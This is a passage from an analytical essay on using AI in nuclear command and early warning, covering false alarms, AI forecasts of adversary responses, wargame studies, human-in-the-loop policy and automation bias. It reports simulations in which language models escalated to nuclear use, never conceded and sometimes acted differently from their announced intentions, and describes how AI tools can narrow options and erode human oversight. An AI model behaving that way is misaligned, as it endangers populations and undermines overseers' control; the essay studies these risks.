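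Lin doesn't conclude that the military should keep AI out of nuclear systems altogether. In Lin's view, an application is less risky if mistakes have minor consequences, businesses are developing something similar, and people have time to review the output. It also helps if people can check the output against a known correct answer, the rest of the system works without the AI, and other safeguards can limit the damage from a failure.

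By these standards, identifying a single heat source is a fairly suitable task for AI, because engineers can check afterwards whether a rocket took off, and radar data can override the answer. Declaring that a nuclear attack is under way is poorly suited to AI. The stakes are extremely high, businesses have no equivalent task, people have only minutes to review the answer, and they may not know whether it was right until the warheads land.

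### Simulated data, parallel running and questioning alarms

Supporters reasonably reply that developers can generate synthetic data, or artificial examples of rare events such as a mass launch during a solar storm. This should make a model less likely to fail on combinations its developers thought of, but it does little for the ones they missed. It could also have made the 1979 alarm worse. A model trained on simulated attacks might have labelled that exercise an attack with great confidence, because the exercise was itself a simulated attack.

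The military could also run a new model in parallel with the existing system for years, recording its outputs without showing them to the warning crews. This seems clearly worthwhile, since a bad model's errors would probably show up quickly. The test equipment would need to be physically separate, or test data might reach the live warning system, as it did in 1979.

However, parallel running can't prove that a model is good enough. Another article in War on the Rocks proposes estimating the chance of an accidental launch for each combination of AI and conventional components, and keeping it below a set threshold. The aim is sensible, but the relevant rates are too low to measure by observation. To show with 95% confidence that a model errs less than once in 100,000 days, engineers would need about 300,000 days without an error, or roughly 820 years. Replaying 50 years of archived data would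 provide about 18,000 days. Engineers would therefore have to estimate the risk by analyzing how the parts could fail, and especially whether they could fail together.

A more promising idea is to use AI to flag possible false alarms but never to raise an alarm. The worst direct result would be that officers doubted a real attack, but the submarines could still retaliate, whereas a launch prompted by a false alarm could not be undone.

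Such a tool would still affect how much people believed an alarm. Suppose it flags 90% of false alarms and 1% of real ones as doubtful. With the single sensor in the example, a flagged alarm would have about a one in 9,000 chance of being real. An unflagged alarm would have a 9% chance, up from 1% without the tool, so officers could reasonably treat the lack of a flag as partial confirmation. In 1979, a tool that received only the simulated data would probably not have flagged the alarm. The rule would therefore work only if the tool had its own access to the sensors, and if crews learned that the lack of a flag proved little whenever the tool lacked that access. An adversary might also try to trick the tool into flagging a real attack as doubtful.

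The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation opposes leaving these judgements to machines but sees a role for AI in attack warning. In November 2026 Agahi, writing for the Center, proposed using AI to verify suspected launches and find faulty sensors, with safeguards to ensure that it supports human judgement. She pointed to the strike on the school in Minab as a warning against relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

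Higgins had made more specific proposals for the Center in July 2025. He recommended that decision-makers always be able to check an AI conclusion against independent sources, and that the warning system keep working if the AI fails. He also suggested using several algorithms trained on different data, so that one bad dataset would not affect them all.

That last proposal resembles the table's arrangement with a separate AI layer for each sensor, but training the models on different data may not make them independent enough. If just 1% of each layer's errors occurred in both at once, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 99% to about 90%. Models could share errors because their developers used the same attack simulator, bought the same commercial base model or labelled their examples by the same rules. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear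 Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed country to review its systems with AI in mind. Those reviews would need to trace where each model's data and software came from, since models that appear independent may share these sources.

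## Can AI forecast an adversary's response?

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation argued in August 2026 that AI should help the President judge what an adversary will do next. The President has to make that judgement before choosing a response, and a warning system can show only what the adversary has already done.

In Peters's example, the United States is at war with China and is considering destroying a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The Pentagon would give a model profiles of Chinese leaders, assumptions about China's aims, details of each side's forces, and an estimate of how much each side has at stake. The model might then estimate a 68% chance of large conventional attacks against American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike that destroys the base on Guam, and a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii.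 Peters made up these figures for the example.

Commanders would treat the forecast as "a single input", and humans would still choose the targets. STRATCOM has shown interest in similar wargaming tools. Peters concludes that if AI can predict an adversary's response better than humans can, it is irresponsible not to use it. That seems right, but finding out whether AI predicts better is difficult.

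### How would anyone check a 10% risk?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time. A single outcome can't show this. If the United States destroyed the base and China did not use a nuclear weapon, the result would fit a true risk of 2%, 10% or 50%.

Yet the difference could determine whether an attack makes sense. Suppose a commander values destroying the base at 5 and rates the harm from a nuclear strike on Guam at 100. If we ignore all other downsides, the attack makes sense only if the risk of that strike is below 5%, so the commander would attack at 2% but not at 10%.

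To tell these risks apart from experience, analysts would need a series of comparable crises. Suppose they accept a 5% chance of mistaking a 2% risk for a 10% risk, and a 20% chance of the opposite mistake. A standard approximation gives the number of cases they need:

n ≈ ((1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.02))² ≈ 36

So they would need roughly 40 crises. Over 40 crises, a 10% risk of a nuclear strike in each would lead to four strikes on average, and a 2% risk to fewer than one.

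No past case is closely comparable. The United States has never destroyed a Chinese naval base, and no state has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between nuclear powers. There are looser parallels, such as India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025, which *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) discusses. But the leaders, arsenals and stakes were different, so analysts would have to guess how much weight to give each parallel.

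Human experts have the same problem. Open Nuclear Network (2026) and the Swift Centre asked expert forecasters to estimate the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030. They estimated 1.3% overall, 3.4% if the United States deployed nuclear weapons in the region, and 1.1% if it did not. By the same approximation, telling 3.4% from 1.1% would take about 200 cases. So nobody can currently show whether AI is better or worse than humans at this kind of forecast.

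### The record of AI forecasters

The best evidence that AI could meet Peters's condition comes from more ordinary forecasting questions. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the median superforecaster on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events.

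Others dispute how much this proves. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, which the institute acknowledges is a weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolates from a separate comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus and puts the best AI systems at about 31 points, compared with 36 for top professionals. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, points out that forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions receive the current market price. None of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. An AI forecasting what China would do after losing a base would have no informed market price to draw on.

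AI can probably forecast everyday questions as well as very good human forecasters, or nearly as well. But a good average score is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If the true risk is 2%, a forecaster who always says 10% scores on average only 0.0064 worse than one who says 2%. By comparison, saying 50% on every question scores 0.25. A system could therefore rank near the top of a leaderboard while overstating the risk of nuclear use fivefold.

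Peters could reply that the condition is stricter than the proposal needs. A model that forecasts slightly worse than the staff could still be a useful input if it made different mistakes. However, the model would have learned about nuclear war largely from what strategists have written. War on the Rocks suggests that strategists may now have a responsibility to write with AI's understanding of nuclear war in mind. If the model and the staff agreed, it might be because both had learned from the same strategists.

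### Why a precise figure can still sway a commander

A commander who understood all this might still rely on the model's 68%, because it would look like a measurement, while most other advice would come in words, such as "China would probably retaliate". Staff could use the percentages to rank the strike options, and anyone who preferred a lower-ranked option would then have to argue against the ranking. The probabilities of Peters's four outcomes also add up to 100%, so they exclude a cyberattack, a strike on a single ship or a private ultimatum, and a commander who studied the percentages might not notice these omissions.

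Nazir and Imtiaz worry that planners would use such numbers to assess real threats, for example if a model found a pre-emptive strike best in six simulations out of ten. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, warns that AI could make leaders overconfident in a crisis, for instance by leading them to overestimate how vulnerable an enemy's forces are to a first strike. Neither work tests its claims experimentally, but the mechanism is plausible.

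Reporting a range would help. If the estimated chance of a nuclear response rose from 3% to 25% when the staff slightly raised their estimate of China's stakes, the commander should know that, because it would probably be more useful than an average of 10%.

### The King's College simulations

Peters also cites a King's College London study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), as a reason not to let AI decide on nuclear use. In the study, three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War United States and Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

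Both players moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% risk of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines between turns 12 and 20.

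Payne counted any action valued at 450 or more as nuclear use, starting with a tactical strike on a military target. At least one side reached that level in 20 of 21 games (95%). However, two of the actions above 450, at 850 and 950, only threaten a strategic strike, so the figure may include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. It is also easy to confuse with Payne's separate finding that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games.

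Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's lesser choices to that level. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear-use band in only 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline.

This is good evidence that a model's restraint in one setting may not carry over to another, which is a strong reason not to give a model a leader's job. It is weaker evidence of how readily AI would use nuclear weapons in general, because the rules rewarded escalation. In one scenario, players were told that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate". No humans played under the same rules, so the study can't show that people would have been more restrained. Payne also accepts that 21 games are too few for robust statistics.

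A model that advises an analyst has to forecast an adversary's response, not win a game. Its own readiness to escalate matters mainly if the model predicts that other players will think the same way. The forecasts that Payne collected on each turn are closer to what Peters wants.

| Model | Games in which it reached the nuclear-use band | Average forecast error, in points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
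|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 85 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 149 | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 97 | 11% |

Depending on the model, between 51% and 66% of forecasts landed within 50 points of what the opponent did, a margin wide enough to separate border incursions from all-out conventional war. The worst errors came when deadlines changed an opponent's behaviour. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* reports that Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would mobilise its conventional forces and avoid nuclear weapons, just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack. The models often identified the danger signs but still forecast restraint. They were also predicting other language models whose recent moves they had seen, so even perfect forecasts would not have shown that they could predict China's leaders.

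### From leader to adviser

In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the defence writer P. W. Singer makes the broader criticism that such studies put AI in a role no government would give it, because political leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Singer worries more about self-deception, especially by overconfident people who misjudge what their own AI or an opponent's can do.

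Singer seems right about the role. But the article treats it as almost as unlikely that a leader would consult AI when weighing a nuclear strike, which is very similar to what Peters wants commanders to do. A forecast could also reach the President in a staff briefing, even if the President never asked a machine for advice. Singer also raises the lack of training data from nuclear wars. This is a more serious problem for Peters than for Payne, who was studying how models behave and did not claim to predict a real war.

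In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in a role closer to an adviser's. The models recommended a course of action in 151 scenarios where the decision-maker was a real country, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In its answers on escalation, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but the models recommended nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time. The gap between the rate of nuclear use here and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because each of Payne's games contained many choices. Payne counted 28 actions in the nuclear-use band that an opponent had a chance to answer, or about 4% of all choices in the tournament.

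Consistency was a bigger problem. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaging hundreds of runs would measure the model's tendencies more precisely, but it wouldn't give a more precise measure of China's. In a follow-up sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but the commander wants to know whether China would keep that pledge after losing a naval base.

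The benchmark has no human answers for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of graduate students, not experts. In four simulations, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan, the models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Agreement with students does not measure accuracy, but the models' explanations also focused on stability and cooperation and included little adversarial reasoning, which would be a handicap in predicting an enemy. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China wargame, so whether models err toward cooperation or aggression seems to depend on the set-up.

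*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) also found that humans did better than the models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields and try to anticipate how their opponents will divide theirs. These results fit the view in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that interpreting an adversary's intentions calls for human insight and empathy. But they apply only to the models tested, and newer ones may do better.

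### Exploring without predicting

Some researchers use language models to explore how a war could unfold rather than forecast how it will. Leo Keay, a doctoral researcher at King's College London, for example, describes his method in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. He gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint. Repeating the process hundreds of times under different conditions produces a map of possible paths, including the points where escalation slows or runs out of control.

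Keay and Peters (2026), in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, applied the method to a war over Taiwan in 2030. They started with material from a tabletop exercise with 15 officers, academics, congressional staff and think-tank experts. GPT-5.1 then played both sides in 100 runs of each scenario, with random changes to factors such as alliance cohesion and leaders' appetite for risk. In the baseline, China won 32% of the runs and the United States 21%.

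The most useful result came from a scenario in which China had already struck Guam with a nuclear weapon. In some American victories, the United States did not immediately retaliate with nuclear weapons and kept wearing down China's forces by conventional means. Planners can assess this approach by asking whether the conventional forces would survive and whether allies would accept the restraint, even without knowing how often events would unfold this way in reality.

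The percentages are harder to use. When Keay and Peters gave the United States more nuclear weapons in the region, Chinese first use fell from about 15% of runs to about 10%, and they concluded that the weapons deterred China. But if the runs were independent, two sets of 100 would differ by at least five points nearly 30% of the time even if the weapons had no effect. The forecasters that Open Nuclear Network consulted associated similar deployments with a higher risk of nuclear war. Both results could be right, because the simulation begins with a war already under way, while the forecasters also had to consider whether one would start. An official who saw only one result could easily misjudge how the deployments affect the risk of nuclear war.

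Keay and Peters say that simulations will not provide all the answers. They still recommend a larger and more varied arsenal of regional nuclear weapons and planning for American first use, based on the simulations, the exercise and their wider analysis. Keay also says that tabletop exercises supported the model's finding that nuclear use becomes most plausible when a side faces defeat in the region. If the model had already received lessons from those exercises, their agreement with it only weakly confirms the finding.

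The best-supported use of AI in forecasting an adversary's nuclear response is to explore possibilities before a crisis. The model only has to suggest some plausible paths that the staff missed, and people have time to reject the bad ones or test the good ones with human players. None of these studies measured whether planners make better plans with such a tool, so the case for it rests more on the expectation that bad suggestions do little harm than on proven benefits.

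Numerical forecasts make more sense for events that happen often, such as whether China will announce an exercise after an American warship passes through the Taiwan Strait. Analysts could collect 40 cases and compare the model's forecasts with those of human forecasters to find out whether Peters's condition holds for that question. For a nuclear strike on Guam, a commander would do better to ask the model what might lead China to order one, and have analysts look for signs of those causes.

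## Does a human in the loop keep judgement human?

A commander who consulted an AI forecast in the way Peters proposes would still choose the targets. Supporters of partial integration likewise say that people would make the judgements throughout NC3, using information from AI. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that commanders draw a similar distinction in conventional war, between AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to hitting it) and AI that controls it.

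A human is "in the loop" if a system cannot complete a specified action until that person does something, such as turning a key or signing a plan. A human is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while that person supervises and can intervene. Both terms describe who has to act, and neither requires understanding, so an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it is still in the loop.

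### Which actions need a human?

Cotton made the broadest promise, which was to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions. This covers warning data and strike options as well as the order itself, but somebody still has to judge which actions are critical. Cotton added that AI would stay "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

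In his March 2026 posture statement, Correll says AI will not replace the human decision-making critical to "advising and executing" those decisions. The change from "informing" to "advising" could matter. Before his confirmation, Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee that better warning data would help commanders "advise national leadership on appropriate courses of action". He seems to use "advise" for a commander's recommendation, not the data behind it. If so, a model could merge radar and satellite data without anyone approving the result, as long as a human commander decided what to recommend. "Will not replace" is also looser than "in the loop", because people can keep a role without approving anything in particular. The difference may only be a matter of drafting. GovCIO Media reported that in August Correll said simply that AI would not replace humans for key decisions.

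Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for strategic deterrence, told the March 2025 panel that "there will always be a human making the decision", and that human will be the President. On the same panel, Neuman gave the human a different job, to "make sure that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right", though he also wanted AI to choose the route for a message. TWZ summarised the officers as wanting humans "in or at least on the loop", which is weaker than what Cotton told the Senate three weeks later.

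Suppose that in a crisis one AI tool merges the warning data, another ranks the strike options, and another picks the route for the President's order. Read literally, the four statements would allow different things:

| Statement | Merging warning data | Ranking strike options | Routing the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | A human must act | A human must act | A human must act |
| Correll | AI could act alone | A human must decide what to recommend | Unclear |
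| Gebara | AI could act alone | AI could act alone | AI could act alone |
| Neuman | A human must check the data | A human must check the data | AI picks the route, and a human checks the message |

Gebara made his remark to calm public fears about the launch decision, not to set rules for software, so it would be unfair to read it as permission for everything else. But his promise is the easiest to keep, because hardly anyone proposes to break it, and it doesn't limit the tools that supporters want to introduce.

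### What American policy and law require

Cotton's wording comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Two former officials discuss its origins in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. One of them, Chris McGuire, had worked for the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. He suggested a similar pledge at the White House that year and remembers Pentagon officials wondering why anyone would do that. The sentence got into the 2022 review partly because those officials had more pressing concerns, and Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge later that year. McGuire thinks it "profoundly wrong" to read the commission's advice as "no AI in NC3", and he expects AI to be hugely useful for early warning.

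A posture review is executive policy, so a later administration can replace it without asking Congress. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the National Security Council, said in the same discussion that a Pentagon spokesperson had recently confirmed the policy was unchanged. But in Vaddi's account, the spokesperson promised a human in the loop for any decision to employ nuclear weapons. This matches Gebara's version, which leaves out the "informing" of decisions that the review also covered.

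Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has two parts. In the first, Congress supports using AI to secure strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and model how weapons work, but urges care that it doesn't make strategic assets easier to compromise. The second is the policy statement on nuclear safeguards, which refers to "positive human actions in execution" of the President's decisions. Congress did not define a positive human action, set a penalty or require the Pentagon to report on compliance.

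Section 1638 encourages decision support but does not require a human to take part in that support. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the provision, reads it similarly. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says that the provision allows AI in early warning and communications while humans keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Encode also says the provision ensures that AI will strengthen human decision-making, but a statement of policy cannot ensure that.

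Vaddi thinks the phrase about execution may cover more than the posture review does. If a President delegated some decisions to a commander in Europe or Asia, that commander might also have to take a positive step before each strike. Without that requirement, a President could approve "option 1A", and autonomous weapons already in the region could then find and hit the targets without anyone approving the individual strikes. No American nuclear weapon has that kind of autonomy now, but Vaddi can imagine people wanting it in 30 years.

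McGuire draws the line earlier, at the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, "all bets are off" and AI might make some later decisions about their use, according to McGuire, who would for now also rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons. That position is hard to reconcile with the posture review, which promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", for decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it, and with the argument for limited responses, which assumes that the President keeps control afterwards and can stop.

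The following year's authorisation act seems to have added little on this subject. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists the act's most notable AI provisions, and none concerns nuclear command. They include a steering committee on the future of AI and rules on waivers for autonomous weapons.

The Senate committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 went further. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). This would make human control a legal requirement, but only for the decision that the Pentagon already says it will leave to people. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill that would also ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee did not include that ban. The draft's nuclear provision would therefore allow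 a model to select every target in a strike plan, provided that a human ordered the launch.

The draft also has a general rule for military AI, which would forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The advocacy group ARI complains in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that nobody has defined the phrase and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. Liang reports that President Trump ordered a rewrite on 5 June, days before the committee finished its draft.

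The House passed a bill in July. The version its armed services committee had approved left more to the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The launch ban will bind the Pentagon only if it is in the version that becomes law.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi considers this statement a win because American and Chinese officials included the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, but wouldn't call it an agreement. The statement was much narrower than the American posture review. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the statement to the policy that Congress was about to adopt in section 1638. The two overlap only in part,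 because section 1638 concerns how people carry out a decision, while the leaders' statement concerns who makes it.

Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account included a call to keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

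Bessent's version could cover decision support, because an officer who assesses a warning or rules out a strike option is making a military decision. But "involved" might mean anything from a full review to a glance at a screen, and without a written text neither government can hold the other to one meaning. Even with one, compliance would be hard to check because both countries keep their use of AI in nuclear systems secret.

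Of these commitments, only the posture review clearly requires a human in the loop for the tools that inform the President, and the review has no legal force of its own.

### How a tool can shape a decision it doesn't make

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe how people could lose influence over a decision that is formally theirs. At first the software finds patterns and makes recommendations, and the human visibly exercises their own judgement. As the software improves, it also filters out data it classes as unimportant and arranges the possible courses of action. The human still has authority but now acts as a supervisor, with little time during a fast operation to question what the software presents.

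For example, the President might have five serious options after a nuclear strike on an American fleet: wait and consult allies, strike back with conventional weapons, launch a cyberattack, use one nuclear weapon, or use several. A planning tool scores each option by how much military damage it would do within 24 hours and shows the top three. Waiting scores zero and the cyberattack scores little, so neither appears. The President chooses freely among the other three, and everyone in the room behaves properly. But whoever chose military damage as the measure, perhaps a contractor two years earlier, had already made part of the decision.

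This is why Annett and Giordano say that authority moves "upstream", to the people who design and approve the system. If a decision goes wrong, it becomes harder to say who was responsible. They also describe a problem that could appear after the first strike. If the same system estimates the damage and then uses that estimate to recommend the next step, it may confirm its own mistakes. Commanders would then think an operation is succeeding because the model's outputs agree with each other.

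Both work at the National Defense University, so this criticism comes from inside the military's education system. However, they offer no experimental data, and much of their argument depends on how readily people accept a machine's output.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It causes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

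The best-known study in a military setting is by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The experimenters also varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

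Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants were also influenced by a description of the adviser as highly competent. That matters for NC3 because any tool that reached an officer would have passed years of testing and would have the military's endorsement. The study is limited as evidence about NC3 because its participants were members of the public with nothing at stake and no professional training in the task.

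*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The doctors could consult or ignore the model, so they were in the loop in every sense that the official statements require.

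The experiment shows that wrong AI advice can considerably impair even trained people's judgement. It can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI, because no group worked without it. It was also small, and judging a written case is very different from working in a warning centre. Still, nuclear staff, like the doctors, would be qualified, under time pressure and using a tool that is usually right, and these seem to be the features that matter most.

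People who learn a task with AI may not gain the knowledge they need to check its work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a test afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants who had asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had let it do the work. A young officer who learned strike planning with an AI tool might likewise produce plans quickly but be poor at spotting errors in them.

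### Would unaided people do better?

Supporters can fairly reply that automation bias alone doesn't make a tool harmful, since people also make mistakes without it. Suppose that unaided officers misread 50 reports in every 1,000, and a tool misreads ten. Officers who checked the tool carefully might catch nine of those ten errors. If they trusted it too much, they might catch only three. Seven errors would then get through, which is bad supervision but still far better than 50. (This ignores cases where an officer wrongly overrules the tool.)

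The comparison could reverse in an unfamiliar crisis. If the tool misread 200 reports in 1,000 and the officers still caught only three errors in ten, 140 errors would get through. Unaided officers might also do worse than usual, making, say, 100 errors. The tool would then have lowered the average error rate over years of routine work but raised it during the crisis. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a good peacetime record can't establish that the tool would help in a crisis.

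Human staff also select and frame information. They wrote the prepared plans in the President's briefcase, and they decide what goes into a briefing. They lose information too, like the analyst's note that could have saved the school in Minab. Software has an advantage over an aide because investigators can rerun it with the same data and see what it left out.

A human staff is made up of many people with different sources and habits, and some of them will object out loud. If every headquarters used the same model, they would all share the same blind spot. A President may also know that a particular general always recommends force, and discount that advice. Learning as much about a planning tool would take a long time, because few people would have seen it used in a real nuclear crisis.

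Vaddi defends the proposal differently, arguing that nuclear use is an inherently political decision, in which a President draws on experience and feeling as well as analysis, and that good decision support simply provides the best possible information. This is persuasive about the final choice, since a President can decide that a strike isn't worth its political consequences, whatever the software recommends. But political judgement doesn't help a President decide whether 40 missiles are really on their way. The President depends almost entirely on the system for such facts, so it matters whether anyone below has checked it.

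War on the Rocks argues that well-designed combinations of people and machines can avoid automation bias while keeping the machine's speed and precision. Training is one way to attempt this, but its record is mixed. The doctors in Pakistan had received a good deal of it. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), an experiment using a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues warned some participants about automation bias. The warning reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. They also found that two people working together were as likely to make either kind of error as one person alone. The military should take this last result seriously because its usual safeguard is a second person. Two officers looking at the same screen may provide much less protection than one officer with a separate source.

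Another remedy is for the tool to show its uncertainty and the case against its own recommendation. It could list the options it rejected, with reasons, or mark a conclusion that rests on a single sensor. In the naval strike example, listing "wait and consult" as a rejected option would have shown it to the President. A second model could generate objections to the first one's recommendation, though it might share the same faulty data. A human team that prepared its own options before seeing the software's would be a better source of dissent, and there should be time for that in the hours after a limited attack, if not in the minutes after a missile warning.

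### Tests for human control

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will mean something only if governments turn the political principle into operational safeguards. A written rule for each tool is the natural place to start. "A human in the loop for sensor fusion" is too vague to test, so the rule would need to specify the check, for example "An officer compares the merged track with the raw radar data and records agreement or disagreement before the track goes to the conference."

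To check whether the officer does this, testers would occasionally corrupt the tool's output during exercises and count how often the staff noticed. If the staff caught 60 out of 60 planted errors, testers could be 95% confident that the staff would miss fewer than one in 20 errors of that kind. The planted errors should include omissions, such as a missing strike option, because warnings about automation bias helped least with those. The exercises would have to run on separate equipment, like any test of warning software.

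The military could measure the influence of a ranking in a similar way. It would give 100 planning teams the same facts and options, listing one option first for half the teams and last for the rest. If 35 of 50 teams recommended that option when it came first, but only 20 of 50 did when it came last, the order would be having a large effect on their recommendations. Some of the teams should include officials senior enough to brief a President, since junior planners may respond differently.

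Staff would also need to do the work regularly without the tool. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI in some of their colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* reports that when these doctors worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before AI was introduced. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the decline. But the doctors were experienced specialists, and a command that relied on AI for planning would want to know early if its staff's unaided performance was also declining. Liang reports that the Senate's 2027 draft would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential military skills.

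That draft contains several other requirements that could serve as checks, although they were written mainly with autonomous weapons in mind. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets, and the Pentagon would keep a central file of failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses. In nuclear planning, such records would show, for example, if reviewers had approved 500 recommendations in a row after a few seconds each. That might mean the tool was excellent or that nobody was reading the recommendations, and planting errors in some of them would show whether reviewers were checking.

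An independent body has to run these tests. The draft assigns realistic testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, but Liang notes that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Detailed test results would have to stay secret, because an adversary could learn from them which deceptions work. The United States and China could still exchange lists of the functions that require a human act, and describe how they test their staff, without revealing any software. Neither could fully verify the other's list, but each would have stated in writing whether its promise of human control covers the warning and the options or only the final order.

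## Why stop short of automated launch?

Checking a machine's work takes time, and the people who do it might hesitate, make mistakes or die in the attack. If fast and certain retaliation deters an attack, the arguments for partial integration also seem to support letting a machine order the launch. STRATCOM's commanders reject that conclusion, but a few writers accept it.

### The case for an American dead hand

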